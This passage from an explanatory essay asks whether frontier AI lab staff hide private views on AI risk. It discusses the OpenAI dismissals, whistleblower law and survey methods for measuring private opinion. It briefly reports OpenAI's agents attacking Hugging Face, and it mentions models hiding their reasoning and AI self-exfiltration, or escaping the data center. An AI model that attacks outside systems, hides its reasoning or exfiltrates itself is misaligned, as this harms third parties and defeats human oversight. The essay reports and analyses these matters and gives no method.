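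The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the dismissals in an article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three researchers had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, readable by people. During the summer, Balesni campaigned for an agreement among companies not to build models that hide this reasoning. Korbak was the contact for METR, a non-profit that was helping OpenAI investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another non-profit, Redwood Research, whom METR had hired for the investigation.

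On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt, on the messaging app Signal, were set to disappear. A week later the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

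Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the leak and wrote that the story had damaged their own campaign. By their account, Korbak had followed policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the company to remove, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

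OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they said the investigation had also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was. The three say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled.

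Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company cannot check what an employee sent in disappearing messages, and the designs of unreleased models are a normal trade secret. Even Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", told its staff not to share such designs. A company may also have proper legal reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private. But Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was dismissed partly because he had warned the board about security, which OpenAI denied.

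The dismissals could silence other people whatever OpenAI's motive was. Suppose an engineer expects to earn another $2 million in shares if she stays. If she thinks she has a one in 1,000 chance of being dismissed for talking to an outside safety group, her expected loss from the conversation is $2,000. If she raises that estimate to one in 50 after three colleagues are dismissed, her expected loss rises to $40,000. OpenAI may have had an excellent reason for the dismissals, but she does not know it and cannot tell whether it would apply to her. Clear rules, even strict ones, would reduce her fear, and the three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to write them.

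It is less certain whether people did fall silent. The letter said that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and Korbak told the Journal that he had heard this from them. He and his co-authors have an interest in the claim, and frightened colleagues would be more likely than contented ones to contact them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Mowshowitz noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the case, but people often avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal, whatever they think of it.

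OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. One recommendation was to let outside assessors work inside the company, as Altman had promised in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Staff could in principle tell such assessors what they would not tell the public. But according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Head Topics, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak with other staff.

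Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms protect secrets and guard against false rumours, but an employee who wants to stay anonymous to OpenAI would be unwise to take her doubts to Apollo.

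Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Citing the New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is the closest parallel to *Challenger* among the AI cases. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter about its security did not mention the warnings.

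If the account is accurate, the two employees voiced their disagreement, but the company did not tell Congress about it. The warning may look better in hindsight than it did at the time, since executives at a large company hear many warnings and some are wrong.

### Staying quiet without a threat

An employee may keep her doubts from the public to keep influencing her employer. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House and the State Department, called this the "effectiveness trap" in 1968, when he explained why officials who doubted the Vietnam War had not spoken out more. They gave way on one issue to keep their influence over the next, and hoped "to live to fight another day".

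Staying silent to keep one's influence is sometimes reasonable. Korbak was inside OpenAI when it decided how much METR could see, and he argued for more access. If he had resigned in the spring, someone less sympathetic might have had his job. But there is always another decision to influence, so the same reasoning can justify silence for an entire career. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her speak out or leave.

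Loyalty can also discourage staff from speaking publicly. Even after their dismissal, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that they had the utmost respect for their former colleagues. People who feel this way may raise a concern with a manager many times before they tell a reporter, and they may leave out the harshest part when they talk to the reporter.

Shares add a financial motive for silence, especially when a company is about to sell its shares to the public. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, and a public warning from her would lower the share price by 0.1 per cent. She would lose $5,000, which a worried person might gladly accept. But the shareholders together would lose $1 billion, and many of them are her colleagues. So their anger may deter her more than her own loss. US securities law also restricts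 what a company may say while it prepares an offering, which gives its lawyers a legitimate reason to ask for caution.

Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, published the day Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026, mentions that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, pledged to donate his equity. A former employee who makes such a pledge has less to gain or lose from what people believe about the company.

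Reassuring the public does not always raise the value of an employee's shares, though. If investors take talk of dangerously powerful AI as a sign that the products will be valuable, the employee who risks most by speaking is the one who thinks the technology is overrated. She also has less reason to take the risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe may give up a career to prevent it, but few people would do so to say that their employer's product is less impressive than advertised. This difference in motive could partly explain why a large majority of the lab staff known to have broken their silence did so to raise more alarm.

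### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers. It covers reports of a violation of the act or of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. No contract may prevent such a report, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

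The US has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal law protecting people who report dangers to the public covers government employees, while protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

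A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

| Law | Who may report | Does it cover an opinion about risk? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | Yes, if she reasonably believes in a specific danger of catastrophic size |
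| New York labour law | Present and former employees in any industry | Yes, if she reasonably believes in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| US federal law at present | Depends on the statute | Generally not, unless it concerns a violation that a statute covers |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Present and former staff and contractors of AI companies | Yes, if she reasonably believes in a substantial and specific danger |
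| EU directive and AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Only if it bears on an actual or likely breach |

In Europe, an opinion can relate to a legal breach more easily than the last row may suggest. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks her company has skipped that work can report a suspected violation. If she thinks the company did the work but reached too optimistic a conclusion, her legal position is much less clear.

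Company promises sometimes go further than the law. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns and says that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Such promises can cover social media posts, which SB 53 does not protect, but the company decides how to interpret its promises and can usually change them.

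SB 53 might only partly help Korbak and his colleagues. Their arguments to executives about models that people cannot monitor could qualify as internal reports of a catastrophic danger. Messages to a researcher at an outside non-profit would not, because he was neither a public authority nor a manager at OpenAI.

All the American tests that mention danger require it to be specific. Boisjoly would have met that requirement, because he could name the part, the temperature and the morning he expected it to fail. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about missing monitoring might have met it too. Balesni's estimate that AI is more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone concerns a far larger danger, but it doesn't identify anything specific OpenAI was doing wrong. An employee who reported only such an estimate would probably have no protection.

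## Anonymous surveys and indirect questions: measuring private opinion

Employees who think AI is dangerous can tell a journalist even if they can't name a specific failure, and many have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Remarks like these show that some lab staff are more worried than the public had heard, but not how many, because nobody counts the colleagues who disagree with the remark or never joined the chat.

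A survey can count private dissenters if people answer honestly. The simplest way to encourage honesty is to make the survey anonymous, which takes more than leaving out names. If a form asks for team, sex and length of service, and only one woman on a team of 40 has been there for five years, her answers identify her. Researchers can drop those questions, but without the question about teams they can't compare safety staff with everyone else.

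Anonymity also doesn't remove the incentive to answer dishonestly in order to influence news coverage. An engineer with $2 million in company shares might understate her fears because she worries that a headline about frightened staff would hurt the company. A colleague who wants the government to step in might exaggerate his fears to help produce that headline.

### Adding a coin toss

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, in which chance protects the person who answers. In a simple version, each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says "yes" whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but researchers can still estimate the total. If h is the share of staff who hold the sensitive opinion,

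share who say "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × h.

Suppose 130 of 200 employees (65 per cent) say "yes". The estimate of h, the share who hold the opinion, is then 30 per cent. A manager who saw one employee's "yes" should raise his estimate of the probability that she holds the opinion from 30 to only 46 per cent (0.30/0.65). The survey estimate is less precise than one based on honest answers to a direct question. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 17 to 43 per cent, compared with 24 to 36 for the direct question.

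The method also works only if people follow the instructions. Someone who is happy with her employer and tosses heads must say "yes" to a criticism she rejects. About 70 of the 200 people in this example would be in that position, and if 14 of them said "no" instead, the estimate would fall from 30 to 16 per cent. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018), Leslie John and colleagues reported experiments in which the method gave lower estimates than direct questions did, and sometimes impossible negative ones. They found that people worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission.

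### Hiding an opinion in a count

In a list experiment, researchers divide staff at random into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Nobody has to say anything false. One group sees four harmless statements, about office hours or programming languages, for example. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer is taking unacceptable risks with AI". Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' average counts comes from the extra statement.

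Suppose each group has 200 people, and the averages are 2.10 for the short list and 2.45 for the long one. The difference of 0.35 implies that 35 per cent of staff hold the sensitive view. If the standard deviation is 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10,

and the 95 per cent interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or from about 15 to 55 per cent. After questioning 400 people, the researchers could not tell a small minority from a majority. A direct question to the same 400, honestly answered, would have narrowed the range to between 30 and 40 per cent. A list experiment would need about 7,000 people to do as well.

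A lab may have only a few dozen people working on safety. With 40 of them, 20 in each group, the confidence interval would run from −27 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. Getting the whole team to take part would not help much, because the error comes from which 20 people are randomly given the longer list. Researchers could combine several labs, but they would need about 1,540 people to narrow the interval to ten points either side of the estimate, and the result would be an average across companies whose staff may think very differently.

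The list can also fail to hide a person's opinion. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals her view by answering "five", so she may say "four". Researchers try to prevent this by including a harmless statement that hardly anyone accepts. They also have to assume that the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others, but an employee startled to find it among statements about office hours might give a low number to be safe.

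Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed thirty years of list experiments and found that reluctance to answer honestly usually distorted the results of direct questions by less than ten percentage points, so for most topics a small list experiment adds more error than it removes. Lab staff with millions of dollars at stake may hide more than the people in those studies did, but nobody has measured whether they do.

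### Rewarding honest answers

Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a different approach in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Each person gives her own opinion and also predicts how many others will share it. She then earns points if her opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted:

points for an opinion = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

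Suppose 30 per cent of staff say that their lab is moving too fast, but staff predicted 20 per cent on average (using a geometric mean). A respondent who says the lab is moving too fast earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 points, while one who denies it earns ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Respondents earn further points for predicting well.

The scheme rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An engineer who thinks the lab is moving too fast will usually estimate that more colleagues share her view than a contented engineer would. She therefore expects her opinion to be more common than the average prediction, and expects to score higher by stating it. Prelec proved that honesty gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large and people start from the same background assumptions.

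Few respondents will follow the proof, so in practice researchers tell them that honest answers earn more and hope that they believe it. John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this on American psychologists in a study published in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists to ask whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 (36 per cent) answered. The researchers promised donations to charity, and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were under Prelec's scoring.

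In that group, 35 per cent admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, against 27 per cent of the others. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, though both figures represent very few people. Admissions of leaving some measures out of a paper, which many psychologists then considered acceptable, rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. One would expect this pattern if people mainly hide what embarrasses them. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that some of the questions were ambiguous and that having done something once is different from doing it regularly. Their objection affects the estimates of how common the practices are more than the comparison between the two groups.

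A small donation would do little to offset lab employees' fear of losing their jobs. Prelec's scoring gives people a reason to answer carefully and without flattering themselves, but it doesn't hide their answers from an employer, so the survey would also have to be anonymous.

### What AI researchers answer when asked directly

The main surveys of AI researchers have used direct questions. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts, an American research group, asked for the probability of disaster, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked respondents to name their greatest worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements.

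| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals, 2023 | about 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording; between 38% and 51% of people gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints, summer 2024 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 11%, misuse 10%, misinformation 9%, jobs 7%, existential risk 3% |
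| Field | 111 people, mostly academics | about 10% | Whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated" | 43% agreed; average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, standard deviation 1.2 |

The two surveys asked about different things, so the 3 per cent in the second row does not refute the first, although O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she sees it every day. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories make up at most about 10 per cent of answers, roughly the same as the most common worry.

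Some critics of AI Impacts say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. Fortune (2026) notes that in the group's 2022 survey, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something as severe, but 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. AI Impacts gave the two wordings to different people, so no respondent was inconsistent, but a median that doubles with a change of wording is not a precise measure of what researchers believe.

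In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 per cent also thought these risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views. Someone with both views could sincerely sign the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk while thinking that its organisers exaggerate.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. In his survey, 63 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But knowing the term correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more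 reason to read about safety. Respondents' opinions also barely changed after they read short passages, some of which were written to alarm.

Opinion in all three surveys varies far more than the wording of any joint statement suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues, who did not define artificial general intelligence, found that 51 per cent of their sample thought it inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. Only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which a minister who had read only the extinction statement would probably not have guessed.

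Still, the wide spread of opinion in these surveys doesn't show that people are hiding their views. Most respondents had no part in writing the statements, and some researchers disagree in public as sharply as anyone does in private. Field cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put it at 99 per cent. None of the surveys compared what similar people say with and without their names attached, which they would have needed to do to find private dissent.

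### Why lab staff are a separate question

About 77 per cent of the researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or research organisations. The rest worked for governments or for companies of all kinds, most of which do not train frontier models. Field's industry group was very small. His published averages are consistent with a group of 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported his study.

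All three surveys found their respondents mainly through published papers, so lab staff who work on products, security or unpublished research had little chance of being invited. This gap will widen as labs become more reluctant to publish. Academics' answers can't substitute for those of lab staff either. Researchers who consider today's methods a dead end, or who think building such systems is reckless, are unlikely to apply to a frontier lab. Lab staff may therefore include few people at either extreme, or they may have moved towards one extreme after seeing unreleased models.

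O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent). If frontier labs resemble other companies, this hints that some of their staff think concern about AI's risks is overstated. But the answers date from mid-2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

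### AIWI's survey of insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin non-profit that advises AI employees who want to report a concern. By June 2026 it was inviting staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take an anonymous survey. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional part takes ten more. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it does not record IP addresses, and it urges respondents to use a private device and network.

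AIWI also has to keep out impostors. It recruits partly through links whose recipients it can identify by company, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory responses. These checks are in tension with its privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The completion metadata may be harmless, such as the time someone took to finish, but a frightened employee would want to know exactly what it includes.

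AIWI has promised a report on its survey, but no results seem to have appeared by late November 2026. The survey covers how people judge and raise concerns and what stops them, so the results could show how common self-censorship is without showing how dangerous staff think AI is.

AIWI was running an insider survey in 2025, which may or may not be an earlier round of the same project. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave interim results on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Of all the respondents, 55 per cent did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. Every respondent doubted that a government would understand their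 concern or act on it.

Koch did not say in those remarks how many people had answered, and their unanimity about governments means little without that number. Even if a quarter of lab staff trusted the government, a random sample of ten would contain only doubters about one time in eighteen. AIWI had also recruited through its own network and a public appeal, and people who know a whistleblowing group or respond to its appeal have probably thought about reporting something. The most fearful may have stayed away, especially if they knew that some companies, as The Information reported, had been cool towards the group. The survey could therefore have included too many worried people or too few, though too many seems more likely.

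AIWI also uses its survey for advocacy. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, it urges labs to publish their whistleblowing policies and quotes survey responses in support. One quoted employee expects that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. When Koch read out almost the same sentence on the podcast, he said it was rephrased. Rewording protects people whose writing style might identify them, but readers should know that they are seeing a paraphrase.

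Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a much larger number from a survey by Movchan Agency: 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns. But the survey question also covered concerns about capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once let a colleague's inflated accuracy figure pass would count towards the 82 per cent. Readers can't judge whether the figure applies to frontier labs without knowing who counted as an AI worker and how the agency found them.

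### What a good study would need

A better study would begin with a complete staff list, which only the company can supply. An independent survey organisation could send everyone on the list a single-use code and store the codes separately from the answers. This would keep out impostors without trick questions and show how many people did not reply. Suppose 70 per cent of those who answer think their lab is moving too fast. If only a tenth of the staff answered, the share among all staff could be from 7 to 97 per cent. If four-fifths answered, it would be between 56 and 76 per cent.

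The researchers would then split the staff randomly in half and ask both halves the same question, one anonymously and the other by name, for publication. If 45 per cent of 400 anonymous employees said the lab was moving too fast, but only 30 per cent of 400 named ones did, the gap of 15 points (give or take seven) would estimate how much publicity changes what people say. Some in the named half would refuse to answer, and the researchers would have to report the refusals, since the people with most to hide would be among them. A cheaper and safer version would ask everyone anonymously what they think and what they would tell a reporter who quoted them by name, though it relies on people knowing how they would behave.

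The questions should let respondents express doubt in either direction. An employee could say whether she thinks her company's public statements overstate the danger, understate it, or get it about right, and answer a separate question about what she thinks anyone should do about it.

Each person should also estimate how many colleagues share her view. If 45 per cent think the lab is moving too fast and the average guess is 20 per cent, the staff are underestimating how common that view is, a sign of pluralistic ignorance. The same guesses would supply the predictions that Prelec's scoring requires.

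Repeating the survey every six months would also create a dated record of opinion. If many employees later spoke out, outsiders could use it to check whether their doubts were new.

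## Do public statements on AI risk hide disagreement? The argument tested

No independent organisation has surveyed the whole staff of a frontier lab, so claims about what employees privately think rest on resignations, leaked messages, anonymous interviews and arguments on public websites. This evidence is easier to weigh once the claim is precise. Someone who says that a public statement hides disagreement is saying three things:

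1. The statement presents a group as agreed on a claim.
2. A substantial share of the group privately thinks otherwise.
3. Those people stay silent because speaking would cost them something.

If a group claims to agree, many of its members disagree, and those members keep quiet, the public overestimates how far the group agrees. If the group never claimed to agree, it has misled nobody. If only two members in a hundred disagree, their silence changes little. And if the dissenters speak freely, anyone who looks beyond the statement can find them.

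The premises must also hold for the same claim, the same people and the same time. For example, an engineer who fears that AI could cause human extinction does not contradict an employer who has promised only that its chatbot is safe for children. The threshold for a substantial share is a matter of judgement, but a minister who believed that a lab's staff agreed would want to know if a fifth of them disagreed.

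Some critics say that reassuring company messages hide alarm among the staff, while others say that dramatic warnings hide scepticism. A broadly worded statement can also hide disagreement about how likely a disaster is, when it might come and what to do about it, even if everyone who signed was sincere.

### Alarm behind the company's message

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and it printed some of the employees' private remarks anonymously. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one person complained of a lax approach to safety at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another worried that a lab could not contain an AGI, even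 though the lab thought it might build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the models.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. His account, which dates from more than two years before the incidents of 2026, covers both the private doubt and the reason for silence, but it doesn't show how common such doubt was. Harris called the project a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid a catastrophe, and contented staff had little reason to contact it. TIME did not report how many of the 200 experts worked at labs. Its article also invited lab employees with concerns to contact the author, which is a poor way to learn how common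 concern is.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on social media that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Without naming anyone, he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their phrasing for the press "to sound sensible" but that he hears "the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*).

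Colleagues backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected this and other posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

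The private messages are better evidence than the posts because the people who wrote them were not addressing the public. In the New York Times article that The Irish Times republished, one Anthropic employee tells a group chat that what Coxon said is "just public-facing now", and another says that Coxon "took the group chat public". But Coxon also wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, many of his former colleagues there had little alarm to hide.

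Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, later published video interviews on frominside.ai with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

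The twelve spoke on camera under their own names, so the interviews are good evidence of what they are willing to defend in public, but poor evidence about anyone else. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, explains that Palisade found people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 so far. The only interview with a former Anthropic employee is with Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative and says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

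Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In their replies, neither company's spokesperson denied that staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was "still ahead" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

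The complaint about executives is hard to reconcile with a September post by Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity. He said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may have meant senior researchers, and an executive can be very worried and still seem out of touch to someone who wants to stop training models altogether. But if Marks is right, frightened staff generally have bosses who are worried too.

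### How many are alarmed, and since when

By Trask's rough LinkedIn count, OpenAI and Anthropic employed about 16,000 people in July 2026. Reporters would have 800 potential sources if one in twenty of those employees were deeply alarmed, and 9,600 if three in five were. Mills could easily have found two dozen sources in either case, so finding that many is hardly evidence for one share over the other.

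Insiders' estimates are vague. According to Slashdot, a researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN that a majority of people in the field "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That majority would include someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

The accusation also holds only if the companies told the public something calmer, and often they did not. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could cause "grievous harm to the world". Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Both men signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Altman's tone lightened for a while. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not expect everyone to go extinct, and in 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of AI that did not mention extinction. Even so,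 from 2023 onwards anyone could easily find out that the heads of the leading labs thought AI might end in catastrophe.

Companies' statements about their own precautions are a more plausible example of concealment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that the company builds its models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Both statements can be true, because the strongest safeguards in an industry may still be too weak. But someone who had heard only the spokesperson would be much less worried than Hubinger.

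Some of the alarm was also new. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week, wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He had been warning of disaster for years, so the change was probably in how soon he expected it. Both men formed these opinions in the summer, so they could not have been hiding them in the spring.

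Other employees had publicly expressed similar fears before the Hugging Face attack. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), posted on the online forum LessWrong that September, urged lab staff to say openly that a saner world would not yet build systems that could wipe people out. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable commented that the world's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless". Another participant said that "Evan", presumably Hubinger, could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic. If so, Hubinger had not been hiding the opinion that drew 40 million views a year later.

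The consequences of speaking openly vary with the employer. The Anthropic employee regularly expressed such views inside the company without feeling socially penalized, but expected other labs to be different. In the same discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a Google DeepMind employee frankly described how lab staff censor themselves. The employee said that companies let people talk to journalists and podcasters if they trust them not to produce embarrassing headlines, and that press offices often demand the right to edit a podcast. Jargon helps, because few reporters will build a headline on "self exfiltration", whereas "escape the data center" is easy to understand. The employee admitted that people who took a recent podcast appearance as the speaker's full opinion might "make some incorrect inferences".

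In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee similarly described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly to check how they would look to outsiders. The employee asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation.

Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said after Coxon's resignation that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". The threshold model predicts such a rush once one person has spoken. But people could also have spoken up at about the same time because the same events in July had frightened them all.

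The accusation is therefore true in a limited form. From at least 2024, some lab staff privately thought their employers' precautions were much worse than the public had heard, and some of them kept quiet to protect their influence or their permission to speak. Nobody knows whether they made up as much as a fifth of any lab's staff. The broader accusation, that the labs hid their belief that AI might kill everyone, is false, because their chief executives had signed a public statement about that risk.

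### Scepticism behind the warnings

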